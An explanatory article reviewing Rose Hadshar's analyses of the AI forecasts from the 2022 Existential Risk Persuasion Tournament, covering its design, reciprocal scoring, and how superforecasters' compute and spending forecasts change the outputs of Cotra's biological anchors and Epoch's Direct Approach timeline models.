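# Rose Hadshar's analyses of the AI forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

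## What was the tournament, and what did Rose Hadshar write about it?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the probability of catastrophes from artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, argued with one another in writing, and revised their estimates. Some were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in the tournaments of Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project.

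Rose Hadshar, a researcher on AI governance, joined the project after the forecasting ended. She helped write FRI's report, co-wrote a series of posts on the AI results for the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), and wrote another post giving her own judgements. Two of the posts put the tournament's forecasts about computing into existing models of when very powerful AI might arrive.

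### Who took part

Karger and Tetlock applied for funding for the tournament in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of each risk. People often quoted the table because they had nothing better. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalled that published definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The organisers spent about six months on definitions before they asked anyone for estimates.

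FRI recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and the experts by advertising and by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments and research labs. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week over three or four months and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, as about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

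Hadshar's post on AI risk and other posts in the series evidently swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts. They give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the table in the AI risk post shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk, which is impossible if only 80 took part. FRI elsewhere gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which fits the table. The error doesn't affect the forecasts, since each median is based on the people who answered that question.

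"Expert" covers all 80 specialists, whatever their field. A "domain expert" is a specialist in the subject of the question. Only 30 AI domain experts answered on catastrophe and 29 on extinction. Another 14 specialists worked on biological risk and about ten on nuclear war. Hadshar's post on AI risk reports the forecasts of AI domain experts, while *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses "XPT expert" for specialists of every kind. Too few AI specialists had answered the questions on spending and efficiency, so about a third of the "experts" on those questions came from other domains.

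### Four stages

All participants had to answer the core questions on risk, which covered 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

In the first stage, participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The first stage provides a baseline for measuring persuasion on the core questions. On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave an early forecast for FRI to measure any movement, which Karger called a flaw of the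 project.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words. Each team also produced a "rationale", a summary of the main arguments its members had made on a question. Team 337, for example, reported that its optimists expected regulation to develop if AI became dangerous, while its pessimists did not think regulation was possible. The lists of arguments in Hadshar's posts draw on these rationales and quote them in footnotes by team number. Both the rationales and the lists are good evidence that somebody made an argument, but they are a poor guide to how many people believed it, because nobody counted supporters when a team member condensed the discussion or when Hadshar condensed the rationales.

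There was also less debate than the plan suggests. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the July 2023 post that launched the report, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another had wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A reader of the report commented that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that discussion had mostly stopped a couple of weeks into the persuasion phase, which lasted nearly three months, and that it had been spread across too many questions, 59 in all.

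### Reciprocal scoring

A tournament organiser can wait until 2024 to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2024, but waiting until 2100 is impractical. For this reason, Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk. They proposed supplementing the usual scores with a test of how well forecasters predict one another's forecasts.

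The method is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two independent groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and to work hard, they can best predict its median by giving their own best guess at the truth.

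Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another might all settle on an easy answer. The 2021 paper gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of these answers, including 0, is then stable, because anyone who departs from the common answer loses the prize. But suppose that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know this, and that all three expect serious modelling to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie must then do the modelling to match her, so 500 million is the only stable answer.

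So the argument assumes that at least one forecaster is known to work hard, and that forecasters share an expectation of where hard work leads. Without that shared expectation, a forecaster who thinks the others are biased scores best by predicting their bias. Karger and colleagues replied that when the others are known to have good records, suspecting them of bias doesn't improve a forecaster's score. This is persuasive for elections, but less so for a subject on which the two groups in the XPT openly distrusted each other's judgement. Private information creates a similar problem, because a forecaster can score better by ignoring a fact that the others lack. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%.

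FRI used a modified form of reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose a participant puts some risk at 1% and guesses that the median will be 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. If the actual medians are 0.4% and 3%, the reciprocal score depends on how close the two guesses are to those medians, and not on the participant's own 1%. Hadshar's posts correctly describe the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but the incentive applied only indirectly to participants' own beliefs. FRI paid further bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others well.

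In a randomised experiment in the 2021 paper, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. The experiment needed questions whose answers could be checked, so its results don't establish that reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts for 2100. In the XPT, superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar noted that superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which would produce the same pattern even if they were no better at forecasting in general.

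### The postmortem survey

Between November 2022 and February 2023, most participants also answered a "postmortem" survey. It had a single round, with no team discussion and no reward for accuracy. It covered some topics the tournament had left out, including engineered pathogens, which the funders had considered too hazardous to debate openly, and the risk from AI assuming very capable systems arrive by 2070.

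The survey's numbers deserve less weight than the tournament's. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In the survey, the median for the same event was higher, at 3.75%, even though the deadline was 2070. The survey's respondents had also given 2.75% in the tournament, so the discrepancy isn't due to who replied. Answers this small seem to have an error of at least a percentage point.

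### Hadshar's part

Hadshar began working with FRI in November 2022, after the forecasters had made their last updates on 31 October. When a reader asked why the tournament covered extinction and catastrophe rather than the broader concept of existential risk, she answered that she had not been around when FRI set the questions, but guessed that extinction and catastrophe were easier to define. She now works at the research organisation Forethought. According to its biography of her, *Rose Hadshar*, she helped draft FRI's report on AI risk and timelines.

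The report, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, is a working paper of about 750 pages, and Hadshar is the fifth of its eleven authors. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It is eighteen pages long and has five authors, not including Hadshar. Her distinctive contribution is therefore in the six posts.

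- The summary collects the main results on AI risk and timelines.
- The post on AI risk asks how likely the two groups thought an AI catastrophe or extinction, and what arguments they gave.
- The post on AI timelines does the same for the arrival of advanced AI.
- The post on biological anchors asks what becomes of a well-known 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra if the superforecasters' figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency replace Cotra's own.
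- The Direct Approach post repeats the exercise, for spending and algorithmic progress, with a 2023 model from the research group Epoch.
- "Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?" asks whose figures are the more plausible, Cotra's or the forecasters'.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a co-author of the first five posts, and its staff did the data analysis and checked facts. FRI's listings date the summary and the two posts on models to July and August 2023. Hadshar wrote the last post alone. It did not go through FRI's review, and it is based on the arguments Cotra and the forecasters gave rather than new research. Hadshar named her work for FRI as a possible source of bias.

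FRI had planned one more post, on how AI was expected to affect society, but dropped it, and the Direct Approach post was added to the series. The dropped post would have covered questions such as when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and what would happen to employment. That is a pity, because the two groups agreed more about these near-term questions than about risk, and the questions can be resolved soon. FRI later scored 38 near-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

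### Terms, and why medians

In the XPT, a *catastrophe* is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* means a human population below 5,000. Ord defines an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one form of this, but it could also happen with billions of people still alive, and an event that killed a tenth of humanity would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

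*Transformative AI* (TAI) has two meanings in the posts. Cotra means software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. The postmortem survey defined it as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year, so recoveries from a slump don't count. An AI could meet Cotra's definition but not the survey's if regulation or slow adoption spread its effects over decades. A low survey answer and a high output from Cotra's model therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, though they are in tension. The survey separately defined *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation by AI.

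Cotra's *biological anchors model* estimates when somebody could afford the computing needed to train TAI. It starts from a *training requirements distribution*, which gives probabilities for how much computing that would take with 2020 methods. Epoch's *Direct Approach model* has the same general form but estimates the requirement from scaling laws, the observed regularities in how AI systems improve with more computing and data. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP per dollar is the amount of computing a dollar buys.

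Nearly every figure in the posts is a median, and the answers on AI extinction by 2030 show why. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.0001%, while the highest answer in the first stage was 21.9%. Among 88 people, that one answer would add a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, about 2,500 times the median. A geometric mean is the usual alternative for numbers of such different sizes, but it would be zero here because somebody answered zero. The median avoids both problems, but it doesn't show that a minority was much more worried, and it would be the same if the person who answered 21.9% had said 1%.

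For quantities such as prices and spending, each participant gave figures for five percentiles, from the 5th (a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th. The posts take the group's median at each percentile and treat the range from the 5th to the 95th as a 90% interval. This interval shows how unsure a typical forecaster was, not how much the forecasters disagreed.

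## What did the forecasts imply about when transformative AI arrives?

The superforecasters' answers imply very different dates. Their median year for an "advanced AI" that could pass a set of tests was 2060. Putting their computing forecasts into two existing models gives medians of about 2090 and 2065 for transformative AI. Yet in the postmortem survey they gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070. Much of this spread comes from assumptions in the models that the forecasters never made, and some comes from inconsistency in their own answers.

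### How Cotra's model works

Cotra (2020) built the training requirements distribution in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimating how much computing went into producing it. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, the group behind the Direct Approach model, lists six ways to count this computing, called "anchors", with Cotra's median estimate and weight for each.

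| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
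| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback over weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty, and the short and long versions differ by a factor of 100,000. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. For comparison, Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

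The other half of the model estimates what a developer can afford. For any year *t*:

P(*t*) = the share of the requirements distribution that lies below S(*t*) × F(*t*) × A(*t*)

Here S is the money a developer will spend on the largest training run, F is FLOP per dollar, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending would climb to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two to two and a half years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

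P is the probability that somebody can afford the computing needed for TAI, which is not quite the probability of TAI. Cotra expected P to be too high for the near future, because regulation or other bottlenecks could hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another way to build TAI.

### From tournament questions to inputs

Three XPT questions overlap with the second half of the model. Question 46 asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment. Question 47 asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of processing power (a billion operations a second) on a widely used chip. Both covered 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 48 asked how far the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, would have improved since AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. It covered only 2024 and 2030.

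Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (July 2023) takes the superforecasters' median for 2024 as the starting level and infers a constant growth rate from the first and last dates. If a quantity grows from V₁ to V₂ in *n* years, its doubling time is *n* ÷ log₂(V₂/V₁). This method does not use the 2030 answers on spending and prices, and it extends a six-year forecast about algorithms to the end of the century. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. No question covered the requirements distribution, so Hadshar kept Cotra's.

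| Input | Cotra | Superforecaster median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These rates can be extended to 2050 as an illustration, though Hadshar's post does not do so. At the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years, $35 million becomes about $300 million by 2050, less than a third of Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025. At Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, that $1 billion becomes about $1 trillion by 2050, although spending would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP a little earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts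 1% of US GDP at about $233 billion in 2021, and 3% annual growth would take it to roughly $550 billion by 2050.

The difference in compute prices widens the gap, since by 2050 a dollar buys about 4 × 10^21 FLOP at Cotra's rate and 6 × 10^19 at the superforecasters'. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives a largest training run of about 2 × 10^33 FLOP for Cotra, with the ceiling on spending, and 2 × 10^28 for the superforecasters. Spending accounts for more than three of the five orders of magnitude between them. This fits Hadshar's finding that, of the inputs she replaced, the doubling time of spending changed the model's output the most.

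### The results

| Inputs to Cotra's model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

A difference of five orders of magnitude in affordable computing takes only 26 percentage points off the probability of transformative AI by 2050, because Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

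The "most aggressive" inputs combine the group's median 5th percentile for prices with its median 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress, so they are not the forecasts of the most extreme participant. Hadshar treated the aggressive and conservative versions as equivalent to a 90% interval, but the range between them is probably wider. If the three quantities were independent, the chance of all three going beyond those points would be one in 8,000. Even the aggressive version gives a lower probability for 2050 than Cotra does, although its price of computing halves every 2.6 years, almost exactly Cotra's rate.

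Experts of all kinds gave inputs about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, but the resulting probabilities of transformative AI were much like the superforecasters'. The exception was the most aggressive expert version, which gave a 51% chance by 2050, the only XPT result above Cotra's. That version is based on forecasts from between 14 and 21 people.

The post on biological anchors puts the superforecasters' median year for transformative AI (TAI) at about 2090, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives about 2080 for the same calculation. The 2090 figure is more likely to be right, since the model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088. Either year is late enough that Cotra would have expected the model to underestimate the chance of TAI.

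### How comparable are the inputs?

Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. XPT forecasters had to predict a chip's retail price on release, while Cotra assumed big companies pay two to three times less. Hadshar thought this explained most of the difference in FLOP per dollar. But Cotra's figure is more than five times the superforecasters', so the discount still leaves a gap of about twofold or more. Cotra also counted gains specific to machine learning that question 47 left out, such as lower-precision arithmetic and memory closer to the processor.

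Cotra's 3.8 × 10^18 comes from a 2022 revision, which raised the starting estimate nearly tenfold to allow for a better chip, bulk discounts and fuller use of the hardware. But the 46% comes from the 2020 model, which assumed only about 4 × 10^17 for 2025. The superforecasters were more optimistic than that for 2025, and the gap between their forecast and the 2020 model in 2050 is closer to four orders of magnitude than five.

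On spending, Cotra expected each year's largest training run to be for an unreleased model, and guessed that such runs were two to eight times as large as the largest published one. Question 46 also counted unreleased models, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their rationales. Hadshar could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the question. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by two to eight gives $70–280 million, and the top of that range is close to Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million.

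The question on algorithms is the least comparable. Researchers can aim directly at a benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, so Cotra assumed slower progress than the benchmarks showed. To test whether this mattered, Hadshar estimated Cotra's adjustment at a factor of 1.7 and applied it to the superforecasters' halving time, which rose from 1.6 to 2.7 years. The outputs barely changed, probably because Cotra limited algorithmic progress. Without those limits, the compute requirement would fall about 80,000-fold between 2024 and 2050 at the faster rate and about 750-fold at the slower one, and this difference would have changed the outputs considerably.

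### Why the superforecasters expected so little spending

One XPT team wrote that its low forecasts applied a modest multiplier to the cost of present projects, while its high forecasts followed Cotra in asking what a company or country could pay. Cotra had started with 2040 and worked backwards. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash or more, had market values approaching $1 trillion, and might borrow up to half their market value for a sufficiently valuable project. After allowing for salaries, data and smaller experiments, Cotra estimated spending of $100 billion on a final training run in 2040. Reaching that from $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to double about every two and a quarter years.

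That calculation assumes that a company has already spent $1 billion on a run and thinks a transformative model is within reach. Most superforecasters evidently did not expect companies to be in that position. Hadshar's appendix collects their teams' reasons:

- Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost $0.2–1.5 billion if the earlier trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million.
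- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and some recent spending might have been researchers showing off.
- Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models would offset the growing size of models.
- Language models were running short of text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022 suggested that developers had overestimated the value of adding parameters, and one team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla.
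- Developers might build systems out of separately trained parts, so that each experiment stayed small even if total spending rose.
- Runs longer than a few months seemed unwise, which might limit the cost of any one of them.

The argument about cheaper chips and better algorithms is weaker than it looks. They reduce the cost of training a given model, but developers can also use them to train a better model for the same money, and competition pushes them to do so. Other forecasters expected strong competition, growing revenue from AI, or a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and so gave higher numbers. The argument about data is stronger, though one forecaster who made it doubted that the shortage would last, because developers could turn to video.

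Team 337 reported that five of its eight forecasters had based their price forecasts on faulty data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article that the question cited. As a result, many predicted future prices higher than chips had already reached. Others had substantive reasons for expecting slow progress, including the weakening of Moore's law (the historical doubling of transistors on a chip), physical limits and a possible war over Taiwan. The disagreement with Cotra about long-run prices was mostly about whether a new technology, such as optical computing, would replace silicon.

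The forecasters knew that better algorithms had made ImageNet training 44 times more efficient by 2019, a doubling about every 16 months. One team extended the trend and projected efficiency gains of 382 times for 2024 and 9,768 times for 2030. The median forecast was somewhat lower, because others thought that researchers would pursue accuracy instead of efficiency, or that nobody would update the measurement. OpenAI's public page for recording new results had received no submissions. Cotra's model later proved most wrong about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that its estimates of spending and prices were fairly close, but the algorithmic progress it assumed was far too slow.

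### The Direct Approach model

Hadshar replaced the inputs to Epoch's model for current spending, spending growth and algorithmic progress, but kept the one for chip prices because question 47 didn't match it.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts (all fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
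| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Growth in spending again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's 80% interval for spending growth doesn't overlap with the forecasters' 90% interval. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time amounts to growth of 32% a year, just under the bottom of Epoch's range. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress, 0.09–0.2 orders of magnitude a year, is fast compared with Cotra's figures but slow compared with Epoch's. Hadshar gave Epoch's range as 0.21–0.65 in two tables and 0.35–0.75 in another. The second range matches the study of computer vision that Epoch cited.

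Epoch could use research published after the tournament closed, including an estimate of GPT-4's cost. Its model's defaults extrapolate past trends and are not its staff's overall opinion. The model's results vary slightly between runs, so the figures are averages of five runs. From about 50 runs, Hadshar discarded three with medians after 2100, which Epoch's staff agreed were probably a glitch.

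The superforecasters' forecasts imply a median arrival date for TAI of about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch's. Both models use the same superforecaster views on spending and algorithms, so the 25-year difference comes from the rest of the models, including how much computing TAI requires. Hadshar acknowledged that, if this requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very short timelines. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the exercise on related grounds.

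### What the forecasters said outright

Both groups also forecast directly when AI would arrive. The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar compared these answers with those from the postmortem survey.

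| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 (survey) | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |

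The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than other forecasters did at the time. When the tournament closed, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2028 under weaker criteria and 2040 under stricter ones. Only nine domain experts forecast the date of advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. Discussion during the tournament narrowed the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI by 38%, but widened the domain experts' by 35%.

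These direct answers are the better guide to what the participants believed. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and Epoch's gives 53%, but the superforecasters' own answer was 3.75%. Their comments during the tournament suggest that they would have rejected both models' assumptions. They may have thought that TAI needs more computing than Cotra assumed, or that computing alone isn't enough. The survey's economic definition of TAI also matters, since the much higher 13% for AGI suggests that many expected AGI without the required growth. A caveat in the Direct Approach post understates the gap between the model and the direct answers, because it gives the model's results for 2070 as 35% for superforecasters and 46% for experts, where the tables have 53% and 65%. The 35% is the result from Cotra's biological anchors model, so Hadshar probably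 copied the sentence from the earlier post.

The direct answers are also inconsistent with one another. The superforecasters' 3.75% for TAI by 2070 was higher than both their tournament answer for the same growth by 2100 and the 3% they gave for that growth by 2100 in the same survey. Experts gave 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100, and AI domain experts gave 15% and 5%. Taking medians can't alone explain this pattern, because if every respondent had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the medians would have followed the same order. The words "transformative AI" may have made respondents think of a possibility that a question about GDP alone did not.

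Wording seems to have mattered elsewhere in the survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, that is, by 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. A looser reading of "AGI" in the second question might explain these gaps, which are too large to come from two extra years. The superforecasters also gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. These forecasts are consistent only if they expected him to apply a lower standard than the survey's or to be wrong.

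## Whose forecasts of compute and AI progress proved closer?

Cotra came much closer than the superforecasters on spending. The superforecasters came closer on algorithmic progress, although both expected far too little of it. Chip prices are harder to score because the result depends on whether one counts the price of the chip or the whole cost of using it. Hadshar expected most of this in her post of personal judgements, first drafted in early 2023.

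### Hadshar's own estimates

Hadshar thought the tournament's and Cotra's forecasts of FLOP per dollar in 2025 were both too low, but that Cotra's would prove closer. Epoch had estimated that the best chips already delivered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar and that the figure was rising by a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, so she extrapolated to about 6 × 10^18. She had no view on whether new technologies would keep prices falling in the long run, as Cotra expected. The tournament's forecasters had raised some objections that Cotra hadn't, such as the rarity of the materials in chips. But their short-run price forecasts had been so wrong that Hadshar gave their long-run ones little weight. She used the forecasters' most aggressive rate, with prices halving every 2.6 years.

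Hadshar thought Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2025 was a bit too high and the tournament forecasters' was much too low. She chose $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million and main forecast of $1 billion, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. She also lengthened Cotra's doubling time for spending from 2.5 years to 3. Cotra assumed that companies would see a transformative model within reach and that spending would eventually match the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Hadshar considered both assumptions upper bounds. Governments might not get involved, and a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated.

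Hadshar expected the forecasters to do better on only one input, algorithmic progress. Cotra had started from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which estimated that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because narrow benchmarks are easy to optimise for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the biological anchors post, pointed Hadshar to a 2022 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu that put the halving time at nine months. He also argued that benchmarks understate progress because they miss entirely new capabilities. Hadshar guessed that Cotra's argument mattered more than Kokotajlo's, but still cut Cotra's halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years.

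With these inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 53% chance by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's own inputs. The probability is higher despite lower spending, in large part because compute is cheaper. At Hadshar's figure, $650 million buys about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, ten times what $1 billion buys at the price in Cotra's 2020 model.

Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast. She had not formed a view on the training requirements distribution, and she distrusted a model so sensitive to its inputs. If it had been very hard to get a significant probability of transformative AI this century from the model, she would have taken that as evidence, but she didn't want to base much on a middling result.

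### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the exercise left out the most important input, the training requirements distribution. If he kept Cotra's other numbers but used a distribution he found reasonable, the median came out at about 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date as far into the future as anyone liked.

Hadshar agreed that the distribution is more subjective than the other inputs and matters more. The other inputs make little difference under Kokotajlo's distribution, but under Cotra's, the superforecasters' figures move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Another commenter thought that even Kokotajlo's date would be notably later if spending hardly grew, but added that forecasters who shared his view of the computing requirement would probably have predicted more spending. This is a weakness of substituting inputs one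 at a time. What companies will spend depends on how close they think they are to transformative AI, so a low spending forecast doesn't fit well with a low computing requirement.

Kokotajlo was harsher about the spending forecasts. He read Hadshar's table as showing that the most aggressive forecaster expected the largest run to cost $70 million in 2025 and $140 million in 2032, and asked whether these people had any idea what GPT-4 had cost. Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out that Kokotajlo had extrapolated from a growth rate Hadshar had inferred, and that the forecasters' actual high figure for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo apologised but stood by his complaint, since the median for 2030 was only $100 million. The $250 million was the median of the group's 95th percentiles, not the most aggressive forecaster's estimate, so about half of the forecasters must have put their own 95th percentile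 at least that high.

A reader defended the forecasters by pointing out that they were writing in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. That earlier investment is a good reason for a much higher 95th percentile, though it doesn't make a median of $35 million for 2024 absurd.

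### What training runs have cost

The median superforecaster expected spending of $35 million for 2024, but Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in 2022. OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023, so it may already have secretly spent more than the superforecasters expected for 2024 when they made their forecasts. Hadshar found it striking that these forecasts failed so early even though the superforecasters made them three years after Cotra made hers, but the gap was actually two years, from 2020 to 2022.

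Discussion did not make the experts more accurate. A chart in FRI's report shows that their spending forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and then fell, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. There were so few early forecasts that some of this change may come from people who joined late.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Hadshar | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $650 million (2025) | $490 million (2025) |
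| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 3 years | 8–12 months so far |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 6 × 10^18 (2025) | 4.2 × 10^18 by chip price (2023); 10^18 by full cost (2025) |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 2–3 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3–2.3 years | about 8 months |

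The $490 million is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch got the same median from two methods, one pricing the hours of chip time at rental rates and the other adding the cost of electricity to the value that purchased chips lose during the run. On these figures, nobody reached Cotra's $1 billion by 2025. Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars, in which Grok 4 cost roughly $400 million, so it was about two and a half times too high. Cotra had moved in the right direction in August 2022, when a slump in technology shares made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely. Hadshar's arbitrary midpoint was the closest of the three forecasts.

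The superforecasters' error was far larger. Grok 4 cost nearly twice their 95th percentile for 2030 and more than their 2050 median of about $300 million. Their actual target date was the end of 2024, but their forecast was too low for that date as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The company spent roughly ten times as much on all its research computing, but most of that went to experiments, synthetic data and other work that a forecast of the largest single run leaves out.

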